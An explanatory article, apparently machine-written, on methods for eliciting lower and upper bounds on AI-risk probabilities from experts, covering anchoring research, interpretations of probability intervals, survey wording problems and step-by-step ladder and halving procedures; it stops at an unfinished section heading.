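# Eliciting lower and upper bounds on AI risk probabilities from experts

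## What bracketing is and why the first number matters

Bracketing is a way of questioning people that produces a range instead of a single figure. An interviewer or a computer program shows an expert a series of values, and the expert judges some too low and others too high until a lower bound and an upper bound remain. The method works for the probability of an event and for an unknown quantity such as a year. Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence ask experts about both, including how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is and when AI will reach some milestone.

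An interviewer asks an expert for the probability that AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. She says 2%, but she might as easily have said 1% or 5%, and the interviewer can't tell that from her answer. So the interviewer starts again and asks whether the probability is above 1 in 1,000. She says it clearly is. Asked about other values, she says the probability is not above 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, but is above 1 in 200. She hesitates at 1 in 100 and 1 in 30 because she can't place her belief on either side. Her lower bound is therefore 1 in 200 and her upper bound is 1 in 10, and between them are the values she can call neither too low nor too high.

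The interviewer chose the starting value, 1 in 1,000. Another interviewer might have started with 1 in 2. Ideally the expert would give the same two bounds either way, but psychologists have had reason to doubt this since the 1970s.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The expert's 2% is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. It can't be measured as a frequency because the century happens only once. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), an interviewers' guide from the research institute SRI International, treats such a number as a summary of what the person knows. Two experts with different information can therefore give different probabilities without either having made a mistake, and both should change their numbers when they learn something new.

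Decision theorists have a stricter definition, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) summarise in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. An idealised person's probability for an event follows from the bets on it that the person would accept. At 2%, the expert would pay up to $2 for a ticket worth $100 if the catastrophe happens, assuming someone could still pay her. If her choices among bets obey certain rules of consistency, they determine a probability even for an event that can happen only once. Tversky and Kahneman had two reservations. First, people bet on a team because they think it will win, so in practice the belief comes before the bet. Second, consistent probabilities can still be wrong. For example, a gambler who thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads can have perfectly consistent probabilities and be mistaken about coins.

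The interviewer assumes that the expert already holds a belief. Staël von Holstein and Matheson state this assumption openly and define bias as any gap between the person's underlying knowledge and the answers they give. The assumption is easy to accept when a sales manager is estimating next year's sales. But an AI expert may have no settled number for 2100 until somebody asks, in which case they form it partly in response to the question.

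A vague question makes this worse. The manual suggests testing a question by imagining a clairvoyant, who should be able to answer it without first asking what it means. "An AI catastrophe" fails this test. "A tenth of humanity dead before 2100" is clearer, though the clairvoyant might still need to ask how far AI must be responsible for the deaths.

### Two kinds of interval

When the unknown is a quantity, the expert can give a quantile interval, which is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. Tversky and Kahneman use the Dow Jones stock index as an example. The expert picks a value high enough that they would just accept 9 to 1 odds that the index will not exceed it. This is the 90% point of their belief, and the range runs from their 10% point to this value. For AI, suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that some milestone arrives before 2029 and a 10% chance that it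 arrives after 2050 or never. The interval from 2029 to 2050 then has an 80% chance of containing the true date. Anyone can check the expert's intervals over many such questions, because about 80% of them should contain the true value.

The range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10, by contrast, is a probability interval, a range of probabilities for one event from an expert who does not settle on a single number. No later observation will reveal a "true" probability inside or outside the range, because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and both outcomes are compatible with every probability from 0.5% to 10%. So an expert can't attach "80% sure" to such a range without saying what the 80% refers to.

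Both kinds of interval describe one person's uncertainty, which is easily confused with the spread of answers across a group. Three experts who answer 0.1%, 2% and 30% disagree widely, though each may feel quite sure, while three who all answer "between 0.5% and 10%" agree with each other but are all unsure. Experts' answers on AI risk are widely spread, but that spread is not a substitute for the range any one of them would give.

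### A scale for small risks

The values in the example ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and on an ordinary percentage scale most of the interesting ones crowd together at the bottom. Log-odds spread them out. To get the log-odds of a probability *p*, divide *p* by 1 − *p*, which gives the odds, and take the logarithm to base 10:

log-odds = log₁₀( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

For 1%, the odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the logarithm is −2.00.

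| Probability | As a fraction | Odds for the event | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 9 in 10 | 9 to 1 | +0.95 |

On the percentage scale, 0.1% and 1% are less than one point apart, while 1% and 10% are nine points apart. In log-odds, the two gaps are almost equal, at 1.00 and 1.04. Log-odds suit this subject because a government that prepares for a 1% risk when the risk is 0.1% has made a tenfold error, even though the difference is less than one percentage point. The midpoint between 0.1% and 10% is about 5% on the percentage scale and about 1% in log-odds. The log-odds scale is also symmetrical, so a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of avoiding it are equally far from even odds.

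People have trouble marking small probabilities on a percentage scale. Witteman and Renooij (2002) worked with doctors who had to supply 4,000 probabilities for a medical decision system, and they note in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale* that a line from 0% to 100% makes it hard to mark the difference between 0.01 and 0.001. In a later experiment with 107 students, they rounded each mark to the nearest 5% because the scale allowed only rough answers. If experts' answers about AI catastrophe were rounded the same way, every answer under 2.5% would become zero.

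Expressing small probabilities as fractions helps a little. Staël von Holstein and Matheson say people can usually tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 more easily than 0.01 from 0.001, which is why the interviewer above spoke in fractions. Their manual also suggests comparisons with familiar events, such as getting ten heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Neither work tests log-odds directly, so the case for using them here rests on the arithmetic.

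### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they saw earlier, even when that number is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

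The first half of that task is a bracketing step, because "Is it higher or lower than 10?" has the same form as "Is it above 1 in 1,000?" One such comparison, with a number from a wheel, was enough to separate the two groups' answers by 20 points.

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was that people start at the number they have seen, move towards something more reasonable, and stop too soon. A later version adds that they stop at the first value they find acceptable. A participant who would accept anything from 20% to 50% would then stop near 20% if she started at 10%, and near 50% if she started at 65%. People can also produce the starting number themselves. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, the median answer was 512. Students who saw the same product written from 8 down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250. The right answer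 is 40,320, and both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little.

Strack and Mussweiler pointed out a gap in this explanation in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). If people stop at the first acceptable value, an anchor that is already acceptable should give them no reason to move in any particular direction. Yet an earlier study found anchoring in price estimates for a house listed at $74,900 when the anchors ranged from $65,900 to $83,900, all believable prices.

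Their alternative explanation is selective recall. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river that long, perhaps one that crosses the whole United States from north to south. If the figure is 200 miles, the person only needs to picture Louisiana. The facts recalled for the comparison are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate, and they support values near the anchor. On this account, an expert who has just considered whether catastrophe is more likely than 1 in 2 has been thinking about how AI could escape control, while one who considered 1 in 1,000 may have been thinking about safeguards.

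Strack and Mussweiler tested the idea on 32 students. Some compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with either 150 metres or 25 metres, then estimated its height or its width. Others did the same for a dimension of Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the estimates of the high and low groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, the gap shrank to 0.24. If the effect came only from having a number in mind, it should have been equally strong in both cases, so the result favours the explanation based on recalled facts. With eight students per condition, the effect sizes are rough.

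Both accounts have since been challenged. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard selective recall as already refuted by other researchers' experiments, and tested adjustment. If people move away from an anchor step by step, they should stay closer to it when they have less time, but four studies with 898 participants found no such effect. The first is weaker evidence than it seems, because its two-minute limit did not appear to make participants work faster. Those with the limit mostly estimated the lengths of only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers, while the others took about four and a half minutes for all 30, so both groups spent roughly nine seconds per river. The group with the limit also did not report feeling more hurried. Two of the other studies avoided this problem by setting a limit for each item, but their anchoring effects were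 inconsistent or absent. The fourth also limited each item, and it found anchoring but no effect of time.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, however, found a pattern that fits adjustment, or noise in people's judgments, better than it fits selective recall. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* treats adjustment and selective recall as complementary. Somebody designing a bracketing procedure probably doesn't need to settle the dispute, because a low first value should lead to lower answers under both accounts.

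*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average anchoring effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after a correction for unpublished null results. It is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, so the wheel of fortune may be an unusually strong case. This is little reassurance for a survey on AI risk, because an expert who reads "is it above 1 in 10?" can reasonably suppose that somebody chose 1 in 10 for a reason. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn interviewers that any value they mention can act as an anchor, and so can the scale. For example, if a question asks for an answer in millions of dollars about something that will run to billions, the answers are usually too low.

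Knowledge of the subject gives some protection against anchoring. Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, asked 62 people to forecast Australian football scores after comparing them with an arbitrary score. The forecasts correlated modestly with the anchors (0.27), and less so among people who played or watched the game often. Those people had seen many final scores, but nobody has seen many centuries with advanced AI, so it is doubtful that expertise in AI gives the same protection.

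### Why not simply ask for the two bounds?

An interviewer could avoid showing any numbers by asking the expert to name a lower and an upper bound unaided. But people tend to be overprecise, which means they give ranges so narrow that they miss the truth more often than the stated confidence allows. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that when people give ranges they claim to be 90% sure of, the right answer falls inside less than half the time.

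Tversky and Kahneman also attribute ranges that are too narrow partly to anchoring. A person asked for a high value starts from their best guess, which acts as the anchor, and moves up too little. When asked for a low value, they move down too little. Bracketing gives the expert other values to consider, including some far from their best guess.

But those values also affect the answers, as another experiment in the same article showed. One group gave 10th or 90th percentile estimates for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median estimates and gave the odds that each one exceeded the true value. The two tasks are logically equivalent, so the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1. Their median odds were 3 to 1, which is 75% certainty instead of 90%. They had anchored on either the value in the question or even odds,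 and were underconfident, while the first group had been overconfident.

Bracketing requires showing an expert specific probabilities, and these can anchor the expert's answer. Two experts with the same view of AI could give different bounds if one started from 1 in 1,000 and the other from 1 in 2, and readers would mistake the difference for a disagreement about AI.

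## Deciding what the two bounds are supposed to mean

Even without anchoring, two experts with the same view of AI can report different bounds if they take "lower bound" to mean different things. The expert in the earlier example put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10. She had sorted the values into too low, too high and neither, but nobody had told her what makes a value too low.

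### Four readings of a lower bound

The table gives four things she could have meant, each with a question that would bring it out. The answers are invented.

| Reading | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | What is the lowest probability you could accept as your own, given what you know today? | 0.5% |
| Study | Suppose you studied the question full-time for a year. Below which probability is there only a 5% chance that you would end up? | 0.1% |
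| Betting | A ticket pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. What is the highest price at which you would surely buy it? | 30 cents, or 0.3% |
| Evidence | How strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, from 0 (none) to 1 (conclusive)? | 0.01 |

One expert could give all four answers without contradicting herself. She can't accept less than 0.5% today, but after a year of reading she might find a convincing argument that AI is safe. She leaves a margin on the bet because the seller may know something she doesn't. If researchers asked only for "a lower bound" in a survey, they would mix these answers together. The upper bound has the same four readings.

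The readings can differ far more than this. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) imagines a coin from a defective machine. Of the machine's coins, 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and the rest are fair, so the chance of heads is exactly 50%. Under the evidence reading, both bounds are 50%, because the person knows exactly how the machine behaves. Under the study reading, the range runs from 0% to 100%, because looking at both faces would almost certainly move the probability to one of those values.

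Under the study reading, the bounds also depend on how much study the question allows. Someone with a 2% probability who could read a history of the century would have a 98% chance of ending up at 0% and a 2% chance of ending up at 100%. Their 5th and 95th percentiles would both be 0%, so the bounds would be useless. Pearl relays a warning from the statistician Bruno de Finetti that one can produce any range by choosing what the person might learn. The question therefore has to state the kind and amount of study.

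### Lower and upper probabilities

The betting reading has a well-developed theory. In the account described earlier, the expert has one fair price for a ticket, and she buys below it and sells above it. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) points out that this presupposes she will take one side or the other at almost every price, however little she knows. The statistician Peter Walley, among others, dropped that assumption and let her name two prices, the highest at which she would buy and the lowest at which she would sell. If she would buy the $100 ticket for up to 50 cents and sell it for $10 or more, her lower probability is 0.5% and her upper probability is 10%. At $3 she may do neither. If the two prices are equal, she has an ordinary probability, which *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) treats as a special case of the theory.

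Being undecided at $3 is different from finding $3 fair. Someone who finds $3 exactly fair will buy if the price drops by a cent, while an undecided person may still hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this difference in sensitivity to small improvements to answer the claim that the distinction never shows in behaviour.

Selling a ticket on the catastrophe amounts to buying one on its absence, which ties the bounds on the two together:

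upper probability of catastrophe = 1 − lower probability of no catastrophe

An expert whose upper bound on catastrophe is 10% should therefore give 90% as the lower bound on avoiding it. An interviewer can ask about both and see whether the answers match. (Researchers can also infer the bounds from choices between bets, as a later section explains.)

The same encyclopedia article compares a person's belief to a committee whose members each hold an exact probability. The bounds are the lowest and highest of these probabilities, so a value is too low if it lies below all of them. This comparison suits the reasonable reading better.

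In *The Measurement of Belief*, the philosopher Suppes (1974) obtained lower and upper probabilities by a method very close to bracketing. He starts from standard events with known probabilities, such as the results of fair coin flips. The person finds two neighbouring standard events, one less likely than the event in question and one more likely, and their probabilities become the lower and upper probability. If the standard events are built from *n* equally likely outcomes, the range is at most 1/*n* wide. Five coin flips have 32 outcomes, so every risk below about 3% gets the same range, from 0 to about 3%. Ten flips have 1,024 outcomes and give ranges about a tenth of a percentage point wide.

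These ranges mean something different from Walley's. Suppes assumes the person can always compare two events, and he thinks of the "true" probability as lying inside the range. The range comes from a coarse ruler, and more coin flips would narrow it. The expert who hesitated at 1 in 100 and 1 in 30 violates the assumption that she can always compare, and a finer ruler won't narrow her range. In the published discussion of the paper, the statistician Dennis Lindley objected to the coarse ruler, arguing that a random point in a square is no harder to imagine than any other standard of measurement. But Suppes also distrusted exact answers because he thought people form a belief only when asked, and that slight changes in the situation disturb it.

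A wide range does not show why the expert is unsure. If a coin has never been tossed, a person might give a range of 0 to 1 for the chance of heads. If two equally reliable witnesses then contradict each other about which way the coin is biased, her range may still be wide, even though she now has more evidence. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the width of the range as a simple measure of how much evidence there is. An AI expert might give a wide range because she has little evidence or because her evidence conflicts, so the interviewer has to ask which.

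### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for the evidence reading. Its main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. You know that two sides are blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you have to give a single probability, you might go by the three sides you have seen and say 1/3.

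Belief and Plausibility are technical terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the gap between them is ignorance. Lohn represents an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N).

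| Position | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with much ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Possible sceptic | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Possible concerned expert | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

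Two experts can therefore both say 25% even though one is confident and the other knows almost nothing. The last two rows refer to an earlier study in which a concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe 250 times higher than a sceptical group did. Lohn shows that the groups could agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it and on how much they don't know. But based on the reasons the groups gave, Lohn thinks it more likely that they also disagree about the evidence for it.

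The probabilities in the last column are less reliable than they look. The formula leaves ignorance out, which amounts to assuming that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones. Someone who expected stars on half of the unseen sides would say 5/12 instead of 1/3. That is a small change for the die, but the same assumption raises the probability for the expert with much ignorance from 25% to about 50%. Raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 has the same effect on that expert's probability, and few people could feel the difference between the two values.

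Belief and Plausibility can be treated as lower and upper bounds on probability in the die example, but Lohn warns that this can fail when analysts combine conflicting sources. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. A standard rule for combining independent evidence then gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, which is less than either expert said. If both experts instead assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, which is more than either said. A policymaker would be badly misled by reading that 32% as a lower bound on what these experts believe.

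Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Lohn had not yet seen anyone use Belief and Plausibility for AI risk, and concedes that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. The answers would still be guesses about something nobody can measure, but they would distinguish "probably not" from "I don't know".

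### Does a range count the same doubt twice?

A probability already expresses uncertainty. So when an expert says she is 90% sure that the probability lies between 0.5% and 10%, a critic can reply that she should give a single probability that takes her doubts into account.

The philosopher Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, sets this out formally. Suppose the expert thinks that several probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … might be the correct one, and gives them weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … that add up to 1. Her probability for the event must then be the weighted average:

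P(event) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

If an expert puts 60% of her weight on a probability of 0.5%, 30% on 2% and 10% on 10%, her average is 0.3% + 0.6% + 1.0% = 1.9%. If she bet at any other figure, an opponent could offer her bets that together guaranteed her a loss. When she chooses between two policies by their expected results, 1.9% leads to the same choice as the full list of weights. Kyburg concludes that the weights, a second layer of probabilities, add nothing conceptually. Pearl adds that nobody could check them, since no later observation reveals a "correct" probability.

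Defenders of second-order probabilities can answer that the range describes how much new information could change the probability. Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one from a dishonest gambler's basement, which he gives an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 50% for both coins, but information about the gambler could shift the second to 40% or 60%. A range in this sense adds no extra doubt to the 50%. Pearl sees no need for special notation to express it, because an ordinary probability model that includes the possible tampering already implies the range.

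The difference matters when someone must decide whether to act now or learn more. Pearl quotes a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on the rate among the clinic's patients. The doctor should ask more questions before doing an invasive examination. If the probability is still 10% after all the questions, the examination may be justified. For AI, a government choosing between funding research and imposing rules is in much the same position as the doctor.

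The averaging formula also lets the interviewer check answers under the study reading. If the expert's probability today is 2%, the average of the values she might hold after a year must also be 2%. There can't be a 5% chance that she ends up above 40%, because that alone would bring the average over 2%. An expert who says 2% now and gives 60% as her 95th percentile has made a mistake, and the interviewer should ask her to reconsider one of the two numbers.

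*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises a problem for anyone who takes the weights more literally. It asks why a person who is uncertain of the probabilities should be certain of the weights. If she is uncertain of the weights too, she needs weights on the weights, and so on without end. The study reading mostly avoids this, because the expert's answer after a year is an event that somebody could observe.

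Supporters of imprecise probability, the theory with two prices, reject the critic's premise that the expert has a single number and is unsure what it is. They say she has no single number, and no weights with which to average the range. Their main evidence is a well-known choice problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. If blue instead has a range from 0 to 2/3, a dislike of unknown odds can explain both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports another explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it, in which case exact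 probabilities could explain the preferences too.

The objection holds for requests such as "Give a 90% confidence interval for your probability", which don't specify what the 90% refers to. It doesn't apply to the four questions in the table, because none of them involves the chance that a probability is "correct".

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that restricts people's freedom on the basis of a probability owes them an explanation of it. They think the explanation could come only from past cases, theory or personal judgment. Insurers use past cases, but there are none of extinction by AI or anything close. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory covers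 AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with a strong record. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. By their calculation, telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and a trillion with another.

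They also point out that nobody knows which number forecasters report when their belief is a wide range. Scoring rules reward reporting the mean of the range, but the median may be closer to what people understand by a belief. The expert with weights on 0.5%, 2% and 10% has a mean of 1.9% and a median of 0.5%. She could honestly report either, although the mean is almost four times the median.

Bounds let the expert give a range instead of a single number, which deals with the last of these problems but not the others. A lower bound of 0.5% has no more past cases or theory behind it than an estimate of 2%, and no track record can test it. The lower bound may be more dangerous in a policy debate, because "at least 0.5%" sounds like a finding. The expert should therefore give reasons for each bound, and a government that wants to act on the lower bound should publish those reasons.

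Still, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk", and a policymaker needs a range to check whether a policy qualifies. If a policy is worth adopting at both 0.5% and 10%, the dispute over the exact figure doesn't matter for that policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also want the policy to help if the risk is negligible, so testing it at any expert's lower bound would not satisfy them.

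### How wording changes the quantity

None of this helps if experts are thinking of different events. Extinction implies a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so an expert's bounds for extinction can't be higher than the corresponding bounds for catastrophe. Likewise, the bounds for an event happening by 2100 can't be higher than those for it ever happening. An interviewer can check both constraints. Disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control over their future, neither implies catastrophe nor is implied by it. It could come about without mass deaths, and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could kill a tenth of humanity without anyone losing control to AI.

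"Doom" can cover both catastrophe and disempowerment, which creates a range even when an expert gives an exact probability for each. Suppose an expert gives 3% for catastrophe and 5% for disempowerment. The probability of at least one of them is 5% if every catastrophe comes with disempowerment and 8% if the two never occur together. To find the exact figure, an interviewer would also have to ask how likely the two are to occur together.

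A small change in wording can change what a percentage means, as happened with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 "most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. Critics noticed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030, so the 23% was a forecast of a vote share.

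An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ greatly from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel gave 23% as her expected vote share, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. Nobody knows how many members worked this out, and at least one said he had misread the question.

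The institute corrected the wording of its report. It defended the question by saying that anyone can count votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and it said the error had no large effect on the report's findings. Both points are fair, but readers mostly want to know what the experts believe about AI, and the survey needed a separate question to find that out. The distinction also affects the bounds, because an expert can give a quantile interval for a vote share, which somebody will observe, while the chance of rapid progress calls for a probability interval. Even a correctly reported "most closely mirrors" would not mean that the scenario comes true, because someone who finds all three scenarios wrong still has to choose the nearest.

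### Two model questions

For a risk, the reasonable reading suits bracketing best, because the expert compares each value with what she believes today. A question could run as follows:

> Consider this event: within some five-year period that ends before 2101, AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. A death counts if it would not have happened in that period without something an AI system did or produced, even if people used the system on purpose. Loss of human control without these deaths does not count. Allow for the precautions you expect people to take. You will see several probabilities for this event. Given what you know today, answer "too low" if you could not accept a probability that small as your own, "too high" if you could not accept one that large, and "neither" otherwise. Please give your main reason for the highest value you call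 too low and for the lowest value you call too high.

Those two values are the lower and upper bounds. Researchers who also want to know how much the answer might change should ask the study question separately and report the result under its own name.

A date is a quantity, so the question on it should ask for a quantile interval:

> In some future calendar year, cars without a human driver may for the first time cover more than half of all miles driven by car in the United States. We will judge this by the US Department of Transportation's estimate or, if it publishes none, by a majority vote of three transport economists. Which year is so early that you see only a 10% chance of this happening before it? Which year is so late that you see only a 10% chance of this happening after it or never?

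The expert gives an 80% chance that the event will happen between the two years. An expert who gives "never" more than a 10% chance can't name the later year, so the form also needs a box for "no such year".

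## Ladders and halving, step by step

A researcher using the model question for a risk must still decide which probabilities to show and in what order. On a ladder, the expert sees values from a fixed list, in rising or falling order, until her answer changes. In halving, each new value is the midpoint of the range still open. The expert in the examples below has the same beliefs as before. She finds 1 in 200 too low and 1 in 10 too high, and she can't say whether 1 in 100 and 1 in 30 are too low or too high.

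### The two-sided ladder

This ladder has 13 values, or rungs:

> 1 in 10,000; 1 in 3,000; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 300; 1 in 100; 1 in 30; 1 in 10; 1 in 4; 1 in 2; 3 in 4; 9 in 10; 29 in 30; 99 in 100

The interviewer reads out the event and then works through these steps.

1. Show 1 in 10,000 and ask: "Are you sure that 1 in 10,000 is too low to be your probability for this event?"
2. If she is sure, ask the same question about the next higher rung. Stop at the first rung where she is not sure. The last rung she was sure about is the lower bound.
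3. Show 99 in 100 and ask: "Are you sure that 99 in 100 is too high to be your probability for this event?"
4. If she is sure, ask about the next lower rung, and again stop at the first one where she is not sure. The last rung she was sure about is the upper bound.
5. Read the result back: "You have ruled out 1 in 300 and everything below it, and 1 in 10 and everything above it. Is that right?" Then ask for her main reason for each bound.

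On the way up, the expert rules out four rungs and hesitates at 1 in 100. On the way down, she rules out seven and hesitates at 1 in 30. After 13 questions, her lower bound is 1 in 300 and her upper bound is 1 in 10.

In the first example her lower bound was 1 in 200. Her beliefs haven't changed, but this ladder has no rung at 1 in 200. The values she can't rule out begin somewhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100, so the bound is set at the outer rung, 1 in 300. A ladder therefore makes every interval too wide by up to one rung at each end.

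A sceptic may not be sure that even the first rung, 1 in 10,000, is too low. The interviewer then continues down to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 until the sceptic is sure that a value is too low. An expert may also contradict herself by calling 1 in 100 too low on the way up and too high on the way down. The interviewer should then show her both answers and ask which one she wants to keep.

### Halving

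Halving needs fewer questions but more bookkeeping.

1. Choose a low end and a high end. Check that the expert finds the first too low and the second too high.
2. Show the midpoint and ask: "Is 1 in 100 too low to be your probability for this event, is it too high, or can you not say?"
3. If she answers "too low", the midpoint becomes the new low end. If she answers "too high", it becomes the new high end. Go back to step 2.
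4. When she first answers "I cannot say", search separately on each side of that value. On the lower side, keep halving the gap between the highest value she has called too low and the lowest value she could not place. On the upper side, do the same with the lowest value she has called too high and the highest value she could not place.
5. Stop each search when its gap is no more than half a unit of log-odds. The highest value she called too low is the lower bound, and the lowest value she called too high is the upper bound.

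Here is the procedure for a range from 0.0001% to 99%, which is −6 to 2 in log-odds.

| Question | Gap being halved (log-odds) | Value shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 to 2 | 1% | I cannot say |
| 2 | −6 to −2 | 0.01% | Too low |
| 3 | −4 to −2 | 0.1% | Too low |
| 4 | −3 to −2 | 0.32% | Too low |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 50% | Too high |
| 6 | −2 to 0 | 9% | Too high |
| 7 | −2 to −1 | 3% | I cannot say |

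The bounds are 0.32% and 9%, almost the same as on the ladder, after seven questions and two checks of the ends.

The answer "I cannot say" serves the same purpose as "neither" in the model question, and halving fails to produce an interval without it. Suppose the interviewer accepts only "above" or "below". At 1% the expert has to pick one more or less at random. If she picks "below", the next three questions leave her between 0.32% and 1%. If she picks "above", she has to guess again at 3%, and ends up either between 1% and 3% or between 3% and 9%. Each result looks like an interval, but it has width only because the interviewer stopped after four questions. Further questions would shrink it to a single crossing point, and a reader would not know that she had been guessing.

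Mistakes also do more harm in halving than in the ladder. If the expert accidentally clicks "too high" at the first question, the search permanently excludes every value above 1%. Reading the final bounds back to her, as in the last step of the ladder, should catch this.

### How the range and scale fix the first question

In halving, the ends of the range and the scale determine the first value. The method can look more neutral than it is, because the interviewer seems to follow a rule instead of choosing a starting point. The last column of the table assumes that the expert keeps answering "too high".

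| Range | Scale | First value shown | First question to show about 0.1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | Percentage | 50% | 10th |
| 0.01% to 99.99% | Log-odds | 50% | 3rd |
| 0.01% to 99% | Log-odds | 9% | 3rd |
| 0.0001% to 99% | Log-odds | 1% | 2nd |
| 0.0001% to 50% | Log-odds | 0.1% | 1st |

On the percentage scale, the values run 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, and reach 0.098% only at the tenth question. An expert who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 has to reject nine larger numbers first, and may well start to wonder whether the researchers know something she doesn't.

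Log-odds avoid the long descent but leave the researcher with another choice. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the range has to stop somewhere short of both. Lowering the bottom end from 0.01% to 0.0001% seems like a harmless precaution, since few experts will care about the difference, yet it moves the first value from 9% to 1%. (How far such a change moves the answers is the subject of a later section.)

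A researcher can separate the two decisions by choosing a range wide enough for every expert and then picking the first value independently. The first value does not have to be the midpoint. Starting elsewhere may add a question or two, but it makes the starting point explicit.

### The probability wheel

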